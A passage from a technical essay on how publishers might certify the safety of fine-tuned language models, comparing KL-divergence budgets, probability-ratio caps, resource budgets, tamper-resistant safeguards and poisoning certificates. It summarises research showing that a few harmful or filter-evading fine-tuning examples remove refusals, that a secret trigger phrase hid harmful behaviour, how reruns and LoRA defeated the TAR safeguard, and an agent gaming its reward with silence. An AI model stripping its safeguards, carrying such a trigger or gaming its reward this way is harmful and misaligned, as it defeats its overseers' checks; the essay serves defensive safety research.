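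The order of the two models in the KL divergence also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor was KL(P‖Q), with the original model P first, which is large when Q stops doing things that P often does. It limits new behaviour poorly, because Q can raise an event's probability to 10% with a divergence of at most ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, even if the event never happened under P. A safety budget needs the order FRPO uses, KL(Q‖P), because the same rise in an event's probability then gives a larger divergence the rarer the event was under P.

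### What a budget can buy

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability b, and fine-tuning raises this to a. *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives the minimum cost by splitting the divergence into two parts, one for whether the harmful event happens and one for which answer the model gives in each case. The second part can't be negative, so

KL(Q‖P) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

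The KL divergence equals this minimum if Q preserves the relative probabilities among the harmful answers and among the harmless ones. The minimum for making the event certain (a = 1) is ln(1/b) nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that doing this with the smallest divergence is equivalent to sampling from the original model repeatedly until the event occurs. The table gives the minimum divergence in nats.

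| Original probability | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To make it certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.01 | 0.37 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 1.7 | 20.7 |
| 10⁻²⁶ | 0.54 | 5.7 | 59.9 |

A budget of 0.3 nats per token allows 60 nats over a 200-token answer, which is enough to raise an answer's probability from about 10⁻²⁶ to 1. No amount of testing could show that a model's harmful answers are rarer than that original probability. Even over a 46-token answer, the budget is enough to turn a one-in-a-million failure into a certainty.

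A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten is already unfit for use, and reaching that rate takes a much smaller budget than making the harmful answer certain, so the last column isn't the most worrying one for a publisher. Even if the budget were 0.3 nats for the whole answer instead of for each token, the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure could still rise above 1%.

### Averages over tokens and prompts

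The average change per token can be small even when the few tokens that matter have changed a lot. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. In one version, more than 98% of token positions had almost the same probabilities as in the original model, by a measure closely related to KL divergence. The team had the original model write answers, but substituted the trained version's tokens wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy on a maths competition from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained version.

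Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, so not all training concentrates its changes in a few tokens. Safety may still depend on a few tokens, such as those that begin a refusal or a compliant answer. A budget for the whole answer would at least count changes to those tokens in full, though it would still allow the entire budget to be used on them.

Averaging the change over prompts permits larger changes on a few of them. A 60-nat change on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.06 nats to the average.

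A much smaller average budget does limit how much the average failure rate can change. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that if the average divergence is κ, the share of unsafe answers can change by at most √(κ/2). This is 10 percentage points for κ = 0.02, but when κ is 2 or more, the bound allows any change. The bound applies only to the prompts used to measure κ. The paper's training penalised divergence on prompts with a safety instruction, so the low divergence on those prompts couldn't bound the model's behaviour in plain chat.

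Setting a separate budget for each prompt has its own drawback, because useful training can also produce a large divergence under the same formula. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the formula to maths problems that a model can solve only occasionally. If training raises the model's chance of finding the right answer from 1% to 90%, the divergence on that problem is at least 3.8 nats. On a harmful request, the same 3.8 nats could raise the probability of a failure from one in a billion to about 21%. The formula depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't separate useful changes from harmful ones.

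The publisher could allow a generous budget on the customer's own subject and a strict one elsewhere. Usama and Qadir tested a version of this in which the developer declares a region of prompts before training, then checks how many decisions change outside it. With ordinary LoRA training for a subject or a company policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. Adding a penalty for divergence on unlabelled multiple-choice prompts reduced the changes outside the region three- to sevenfold. A few hundred to a few thousand samples were then enough to certify that at most 5% of decisions outside the region had changed.

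That procedure checks one finished model at a time, so each fine-tune still has to be tested. It also failed on open-ended chat. Processing the prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the unchanged model's answers, because tiny numerical differences can make a long answer diverge. And a limit on how many decisions change doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

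A training penalty also works only while customers keep using it. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), emergent misalignment spreads after very little training without the penalty.

### Staying close to an imitation of a safe person

A budget can also fail because the model at its centre only approximates something safe. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for an agent that maximises a flawed reward within a KL budget around a base model trained to imitate trusted people. (This is a different Cohen from the author of the 2019 smoothing result.)

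They start from the fact that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, while the imitation takes it 0.1% of the time. KL(person‖imitation) is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But an agent identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the person.

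The same failure affects customers who build on one another's models. Suppose one customer raises the probability of an event from 10⁻²⁶ to 1%, a change of 0.54 nats. A second customer then starts from that model and makes the event certain, a change of another 4.6 nats. The final model is 60 nats from the original, although the two steps add up to about 5. L2 distance avoids this problem because two changes can never move the weights further than the sum of their lengths. With an output budget, everyone has to measure from the publisher's model, however many customers have changed it since.

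Cohen and colleagues then prove that a modest budget may hardly constrain an agent in a new situation. The base model in their theorem is an ideal predictor that gives weight to every computer program that might have produced the trusted people's actions, with more weight on shorter programs. Any program that imitates those people can be altered by adding a few lines that make it pursue the reward once some event E has happened. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of training data from before E can change their relative weight. If the added lines take k bits, the altered program keeps at least 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the original.

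When E happens, the predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ or more, and an agent can adopt it within a budget of about 0.69k nats. If E and the reward are simple to describe, k is small. More training data helps only by making it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet, and this effect grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal predictor isn't a real learning algorithm, so the theorem is a warning about careful imitation in general, not a bound for any existing model.

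They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. It had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, compared with the 77 that 0.3 nats per token would allow. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, since a silent student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. It used most of its budget at the start, after which the base model gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, it stayed silent less reliably.

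An automated judge preferred the untrained teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent. Lengthening the conversation under the same total budget lowered the divergence per token but didn't make the silence less frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should count total divergence. A silent teacher poses little danger, but the experiment shows how an optimiser can use a small budget to switch a model into a different pattern of behaviour for the rest of a conversation.

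### Why total variation does worse

Replacing KL divergence with an ordinary distance doesn't help. The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It obeys the triangle inequality, but moving 1% of the probability to an answer the original model would never give counts the same as moving it to a common one. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent limited in this way raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions the limit was meant to prevent, even when the base model is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

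KL(Q‖P) has the advantage that any outcome with zero probability under the base model P also has zero probability under any model Q within a finite budget. This protects very little for an ordinary language model, which gives every token at least a tiny probability. Some software cuts off the least likely tokens, which creates true zeros. But if P includes that cutoff, any fine-tuned model that can produce a removed token has infinite divergence from P, so many harmless models would exceed any finite budget.

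Cohen and colleagues instead propose changing the base model to one that, with high confidence, never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would, and that requests help when its uncertainty is high. A KL budget around such a model is at least as strict as the same budget around the person's own action probabilities. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Capping the probability ratio

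A stricter limit on outputs is to cap how much more likely any answer can become. For every prompt x and every answer y, require

Q(y|x) ≤ C · P(y|x)

The total probability of harmful answers is the sum of their individual probabilities, so it can't rise by more than a factor of C either. With C = 100, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ can rise to at most 10⁻⁷.

The idea comes from quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to always choosing the highest-scoring action. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of them. With q = 0.01, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the ordinary distribution. This holds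 for any measure of harm, including one the designers didn't think of.

The cap implies a KL budget of ln C per prompt, or 4.6 nats for C = 100, but a KL budget doesn't imply the cap. A budget of 4.6 nats would let the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure rise to about 25%, while the cap limits it to one in ten million. The next table applies this to a publisher who wants the failure rate in some context to stay below 1% for every model in the domain. The last column uses the rule of three for 95% confidence.

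| Limit on each whole answer | Highest failure rate the original may have | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 0.01 nats | 0.16% | about 1,900 |
| KL of 0.1 nats | 0.000017% | about 18 million |
| KL of 0.3 nats | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| KL of 4.6 nats | about 10⁻²⁰² | out of reach |
| Probability ratio of 100 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

A ratio cap of 100 therefore permits a large change in behaviour, and the publisher still has a test that is easy to run. The proof doesn't involve the weights, so it applies to models of any size.

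Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee depends on the unmeasured part of the reward having an upper limit. If ordinary actions do a lot of hidden harm but also have hidden benefits that offset it, a quantilizer might keep the harm and lose the benefits. A safety certificate that counts only harmful answers avoids this problem because a failure rate can't be negative.

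Repetition is a more serious difficulty. If the cap lets each answer become at most 100 times as likely, a sequence of ten answers could become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. MIRI mentions that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For an agent that takes hundreds of actions, the cap would have to apply to the whole task.

### Checking the cap

The two probabilities are easy to compare for any single answer, because both models output them. But the cap has to hold for every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 200 tokens, which is too many to check. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that having so many sequences also makes it infeasible to calculate a model's exact probability of producing something harmful.

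Sampling can easily miss a violation. If fine-tuning raises the failure rate 10,000-fold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, an inspector who draws 1,000 answers from each model will almost certainly see no failures in either. Sampling can still support a weaker guarantee. If the inspector draws n answers from the fine-tuned model and none exceeds the 100-fold cap, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3/n of its answers do, so its failure rate is at most 100 times the original's, plus 3/n. With three million samples, 3/n is one in a million. But the inspector has to repeat the test for each fine-tuned model and each context.

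A customer can also satisfy the cap without any test. If the released model writes 100 answers and the customer's own software picks the best one, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as before. This takes about 100 times as much compute, and it uses the original model without fine-tuning it.

### Why useful fine-tuning breaks the cap

The cap keeps rare answers rare whether they are harmful or useful. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a model that is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the original distribution. If a model answers English questions in Welsh one time in a million, a customer who wants Welsh answers needs a cap that allows a ratio close to a million.

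Even a change of style soon reaches the limit, because probability ratios multiply from token to token. If a 200-token answer may become at most 100 times as likely, each token can become only 2.3% more likely on average. Reinforcement learning for maths changes few tokens, and the trained model's new first choice was usually among the original model's top three. But if 38 of those tokens doubled in probability, the answer would become about 3 × 10¹¹ times as likely.

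Most customers would probably exceed the cap, judging by the fine-tuned models that Sabbaghi and colleagues measured. KL(Q‖P) is the average logarithm of the ratio over the fine-tuned model's own answers, so a model with a divergence above 4.6 nats must exceed a cap of 100 on at least one answer. For 200-token answers, this threshold is 0.023 nats per token, near the bottom of the 0.02 to 0.3 range where most of their models fell.

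Applying the cap only to harmful answers would leave customers free to change everything else. The publisher's proof would still work. But to show that a fine-tuned model belonged to the domain, someone would have to measure how often it gave harmful answers, and the certificate was supposed to make that test unnecessary.

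## Defining the domain by what a fine-tuner can do

Weight distance and output divergence both describe where a fine-tuned model ends up. A publisher could instead describe how people get there. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers on image classifiers by what each is free to submit, and a publisher can sort fine-tuners by the data, training time and access they have. A limit on these is a resource budget. The domain is then

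{ Train(θ, D, c) : D is an allowed dataset, c is an allowed choice of settings }

where Train is the training procedure. The settings c include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the batch size (how many examples the model reads before each change to its weights). Somebody with the stated means could actually make every model in this set, whereas a ball consists mostly of models that no training run would produce. To find out whether a model belongs to the domain, an inspector looks at the training records instead of the weights or the answers.

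### Who fine-tunes, and with what

The law firm that trains a model on its contracts has harmless data and no wish to change the model's character. A customer of a fine-tuning service may have harmful data, but the service limits what the customer can do with it. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result without seeing the weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where customers could set only the number of passes over the data. The company can also screen the data, test the finished model and monitor its conversations.

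Someone who has downloaded the weights faces none of these controls. They can train on any data with any software, edit or delete individual weights, and alter activations directly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that leading publishers of open weights thoroughly test what their models can do after the safeguards are removed.

The next table gives a possible domain for each of these people, based on dataset sizes and step counts from the experiments described below. The compute figures are for a model with 7 billion weights and 200 tokens per example, using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

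| Fine-tuner | Examples | Steps | Compute (operations) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with harmless data | 50,000, read once | about 400 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | own data, recommended settings |
| Service customer with harmful data | 100, read five times | 50 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | own data, number of passes |
| Holder of open weights | 32,000, any content | 500 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | everything |

The harmful run on the service uses about 1% of the compute of the harmless one, so any compute limit that allows the harmless run also allows the harmful one. A radius had the same problem when the harmful fine-tunes moved the weights less than the harmless ones. The limits on data and access therefore have to separate the two.

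### What ten examples did

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst score.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
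| 10 examples written to pass a content filter | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

The rates before training differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 and took five steps for Llama-2.

These models date from 2023, and OpenAI learned of the results before publication, so its service has probably changed. But later results show the same problem in GPT-4.1 (trained on insecure code) and Qwen2.5-7B (trained on harmless Dolly examples).

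A certificate is impossible if even one model in the domain is unsafe, so a limit of ten fine-tuning examples was too high to certify the 2023 models if customers could choose the examples freely. A lower limit would make fine-tuning useless to other customers, so a service has to rely on its own controls as well as on the model.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested some of those controls. Three public moderation tools flagged between 17% and 27% of the answers in the 100-example harmful dataset. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, but none of ten others written to pass a filter. Mixing 100 safety examples into the harmful dataset cut GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. One fine-tuned model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on the ordinary test but 63.3% when the prompts contained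 a secret phrase.

### Harmless data and training settings

The results for Alpaca and Dolly suggest that even the domain of harmless customers contains unsafe models. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this damage comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned small Llama models on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update. Better settings reduced the share of unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62%, and the models followed instructions about as well. Keeping a running average of the weights during training, so that the model changed less abruptly, reduced the share to about 3%.

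These figures come from keyword matching, so they deserve some caution. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, had also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage.

A budget for harmless customers should therefore limit the training settings as well as the amount of data. The number of examples alone is a poor guide to safety. Kim and colleagues found 15.96% unsafe answers after training on about 14,400 Dolly examples, but only 0.19% after 50,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless dataset. Limiting compute alone could make things worse, because the runs with gentler settings made more passes through the data to compensate for slower learning, so a tight limit would have excluded them first.

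A publisher could release recommended settings with the weights and certify only the models that customers make by following them. Law firms would have little reason to object. Still, 3% to 5% unsafe answers would fail the 1% limit used in earlier examples. These rates were also measured on only a few datasets, so they don't establish a bound for every harmless dataset.

### A safeguard with a stated budget

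Researchers have also tried to build models that stay safe when a hostile person has the weights. The best-known attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their threat model lets the attacker change any weight but limits the attacker's compute, for instance to about 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes attackers who can use a large fraction of the compute that went into the original training, because they could train an unprotected model of their own. It also excludes attacks that use only prompts.

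TAR first trains the model to do badly on a restricted subject. It then repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps, measures how much of the restricted ability the attack recovers, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the next attack will recover less. A second term in the training objective penalises the loss of ordinary abilities.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied this to Llama-3-8B and tested it with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. On the biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. After up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with other safeguards averaged 61% to 66%. TAR also reduced accuracy on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks,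 63.9% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

The average for biology was 35.2%, but results varied widely between attacks. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or below, while six brought it back to between 52% and 68%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR resists LoRA-type fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates less reliably. Someone who wants the restricted knowledge will use whichever attack works, so a certificate would have to use the highest result, 68%, rather than the average.

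*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR within its threat model. An earlier version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps and reported 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of those attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. That version had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the other reached about 45% on the biology questions. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60% for all three attacks.

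The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything, but there had been too few tests. If an attack works one time in five, a single test will miss it 80% of the time, while an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A resource budget should therefore include the number of attempts. Averaging over several runs, as the published TAR paper does, doesn't solve this, because an attacker keeps the best result.

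Switching to a widely used training program and changing the learning-rate schedule also made attacks more reliable. LoRA largely defeated the safeguard, as the earlier TAR paper had reported, but only 2 of that paper's 28 attacks used LoRA, so this barely affected the average. Fine-tuning on data that contained none of the restricted material also restored most of the ability, which suggests that TAR had made the knowledge hard to reach but had not removed it.

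Qi, Wei and colleagues found similar problems with another safeguard, RepNoise. Its inventors had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the training data, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an unprotected one at two of the three learning rates they tested.

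They allow that such safeguards may still make attacks harder. They advise confining each claim to a well-defined threat model and then testing it hard within those limits. They compare this to the rating of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

The comparison is a good guide to wording a claim, but it makes the claim seem more useful than it is. Fifteen minutes of resistance is valuable if a guard will arrive in ten, but nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model at home. Once one person has removed the safeguards, everyone else can copy the result.

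### Bounding every model that training can reach

Testing more attacks can't prove that all the models in a domain are safe. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, obtain proofs for small networks by following a whole set of training runs at once. They assume that someone may have altered up to n examples in each batch of a known dataset. Their method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each step, it calculates the range of updates that any allowed alteration could cause from any weights within the current limits, then moves the limits to include all the results. When training ends, the limits form a box that contains every set of weights training could have reached.

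Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. At each step, the weight moves a tenth of the way towards the average label in a batch of four. All the labels are 1, but an attacker may change one label per batch to anything between 0 and 2, so the average can be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25. After one step, the weight lies between 0.075 and 0.125. After two steps, its true range is 0.1425 to 0.2375, but the simplest version of the method gives 0.1375 to 0.2425. This range is too wide because its lower end combines the lowest weight with an update calculated from the highest one, and its upper end does the reverse. Bound propagation through layers has the same kind of slack.

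The error compounds, so after 100 steps the true range is 0.5 wide and the calculated range is about 6,900 wide. The method therefore often needs larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

Once there is a box, bound propagation can search it for the worst score:

lowest score over all allowed datasets ≥ lowest score over the box

The result is a region of weight space like those in earlier sections, but its size and shape now follow from what someone could do to the data.

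Sosnin, Müller and colleagues tried this on networks far smaller than language models. One predicted household electricity use and had a single hidden layer of 50 units. Another classified retinal scans, and they certified only the fine-tuning of its final dense layers on a new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 of the 3,000 scans of that disease in each batch could be mislabeled. The main obstacle is again that the bounds loosen with depth, rather than computing time, since the calculation usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

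More precise bounds exist, but they take far more computing. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) write an entire training run as one optimisation problem, with a separate copy of every weight for each step. A model with 7 billion weights trained for 400 steps would give 2.8 trillion unknowns, and this type of problem is NP-hard in general. They also describe ways to split the problem into smaller parts, though this loses some precision.

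### Voting among separately trained copies

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify language models with 1 to 4 billion weights without analyzing the weights. They divide the fine-tuning data into separate parts, train one copy of the model on each part, and have the copies vote on each token. An altered example can affect only the copy trained on it. At worst, that copy switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. A token that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes therefore still wins if someone alters k examples.

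In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a model that had to choose the right software tool for a task. In the median case, forcing the system to choose a particular wrong tool would have required altering at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. The system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the copies one after another on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, though running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

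They also certified that altered data couldn't make a model produce a particular harmful answer. With 20 copies, the guarantee covered the first 20 to 25 tokens on average when one example was altered, and the first 8 or 9 when nine were. It rules out only specified pieces of text, so it is much narrower than a guarantee that the persona is safe.

Differential privacy, which Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues also study, gives a guarantee similar to the cap on probability ratios. Training with suitable random noise ensures that replacing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. (Here ε is a privacy parameter, not a radius.) Ignoring the allowance, the limit for replacing k examples is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten bad examples could make an unsafe model at most 2.7 times as likely, and a hundred could make it up to 22,000 times as likely.

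All of these guarantees depend on a known dataset and a limit on how many examples differ from it. Each one covers a ball of datasets whose radius is the maximum number of altered examples. Such a guarantee would suit a law firm worried that a rival had planted a few documents among its contracts. It doesn't help with a service customer who chooses every example, because that customer would control all 500 votes. It also doesn't let a publisher certify a release in advance, because the publisher doesn't know which datasets customers will start from.

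### A compute budget in European law

European regulators already use a resource budget, though for a different purpose. It helps them decide when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose AI model also becomes a "provider" with duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission (2025) set out the test in guidelines published in July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

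A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate the original compute uses a fixed figure instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, a legal category for the most powerful models, and a third of 10²³ for others. For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting it and summarising the added training data. Someone who modifies a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to its *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

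The threshold has practical advantages as a budget. Modifiers can check it from their own records, without access to the original company's tests, and it grows with the size of the original model. But it is far too high to serve as a safety limit. By the same estimate as in the table of fine-tuners, training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations, so the threshold for that model is about 3 × 10²². Fine-tuning it on ten examples, five times each, takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, some 67 million times less. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

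That isn't a flaw in the law, because the threshold decides who has to do the paperwork for a new model, and a firm that trains on a few thousand contracts shouldn't have to. But modifications below the threshold aren't necessarily safe.

### How long a budget stays meaningful

A resource budget describes real fine-tuners better than a ball does, but what someone can do within it can change as methods improve. For example, Gröger and colleagues matched LoRA's accuracy while training less than 1% as many parameters. A limit of 500 steps or 10¹⁷ operations may therefore allow more next year than it does today. A proof about a ball of weights doesn't have this problem, because it covers every model in the ball however somebody made it.

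Attackers may not need to fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that known attacks without any fine-tuning raised success rates against protected open models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A certificate that limits only the number of training steps would count these attacks as zero steps.

The budget keeps its meaning if the certificate specifies the exact training procedure as well as the limits on data and settings. Any new method then falls outside the certificate's domain. This works well for a fine-tuning service, because the company runs the training code itself and can refuse any other procedure.

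Such a company could convert its budget into a norm ball. If it trains by plain gradient descent with learning rate α and clips each gradient to a norm of at most κ, then T steps can move the weights by at most αTκ, whatever data the customer uploads. To keep 400 steps within the radius of 0.0038 that smoothing gave for Qwen2.5-7B, with κ = 1, the learning rate could be at most 0.0000095. Each step would be about 90,000 times shorter than an ordinary Adam step at a similar learning rate, so fine-tuning might teach the model very little.

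With open weights, nobody can enforce limits on the fine-tuning procedure, the number of steps or the choice of data, so the budget is only a forecast of what people will do.
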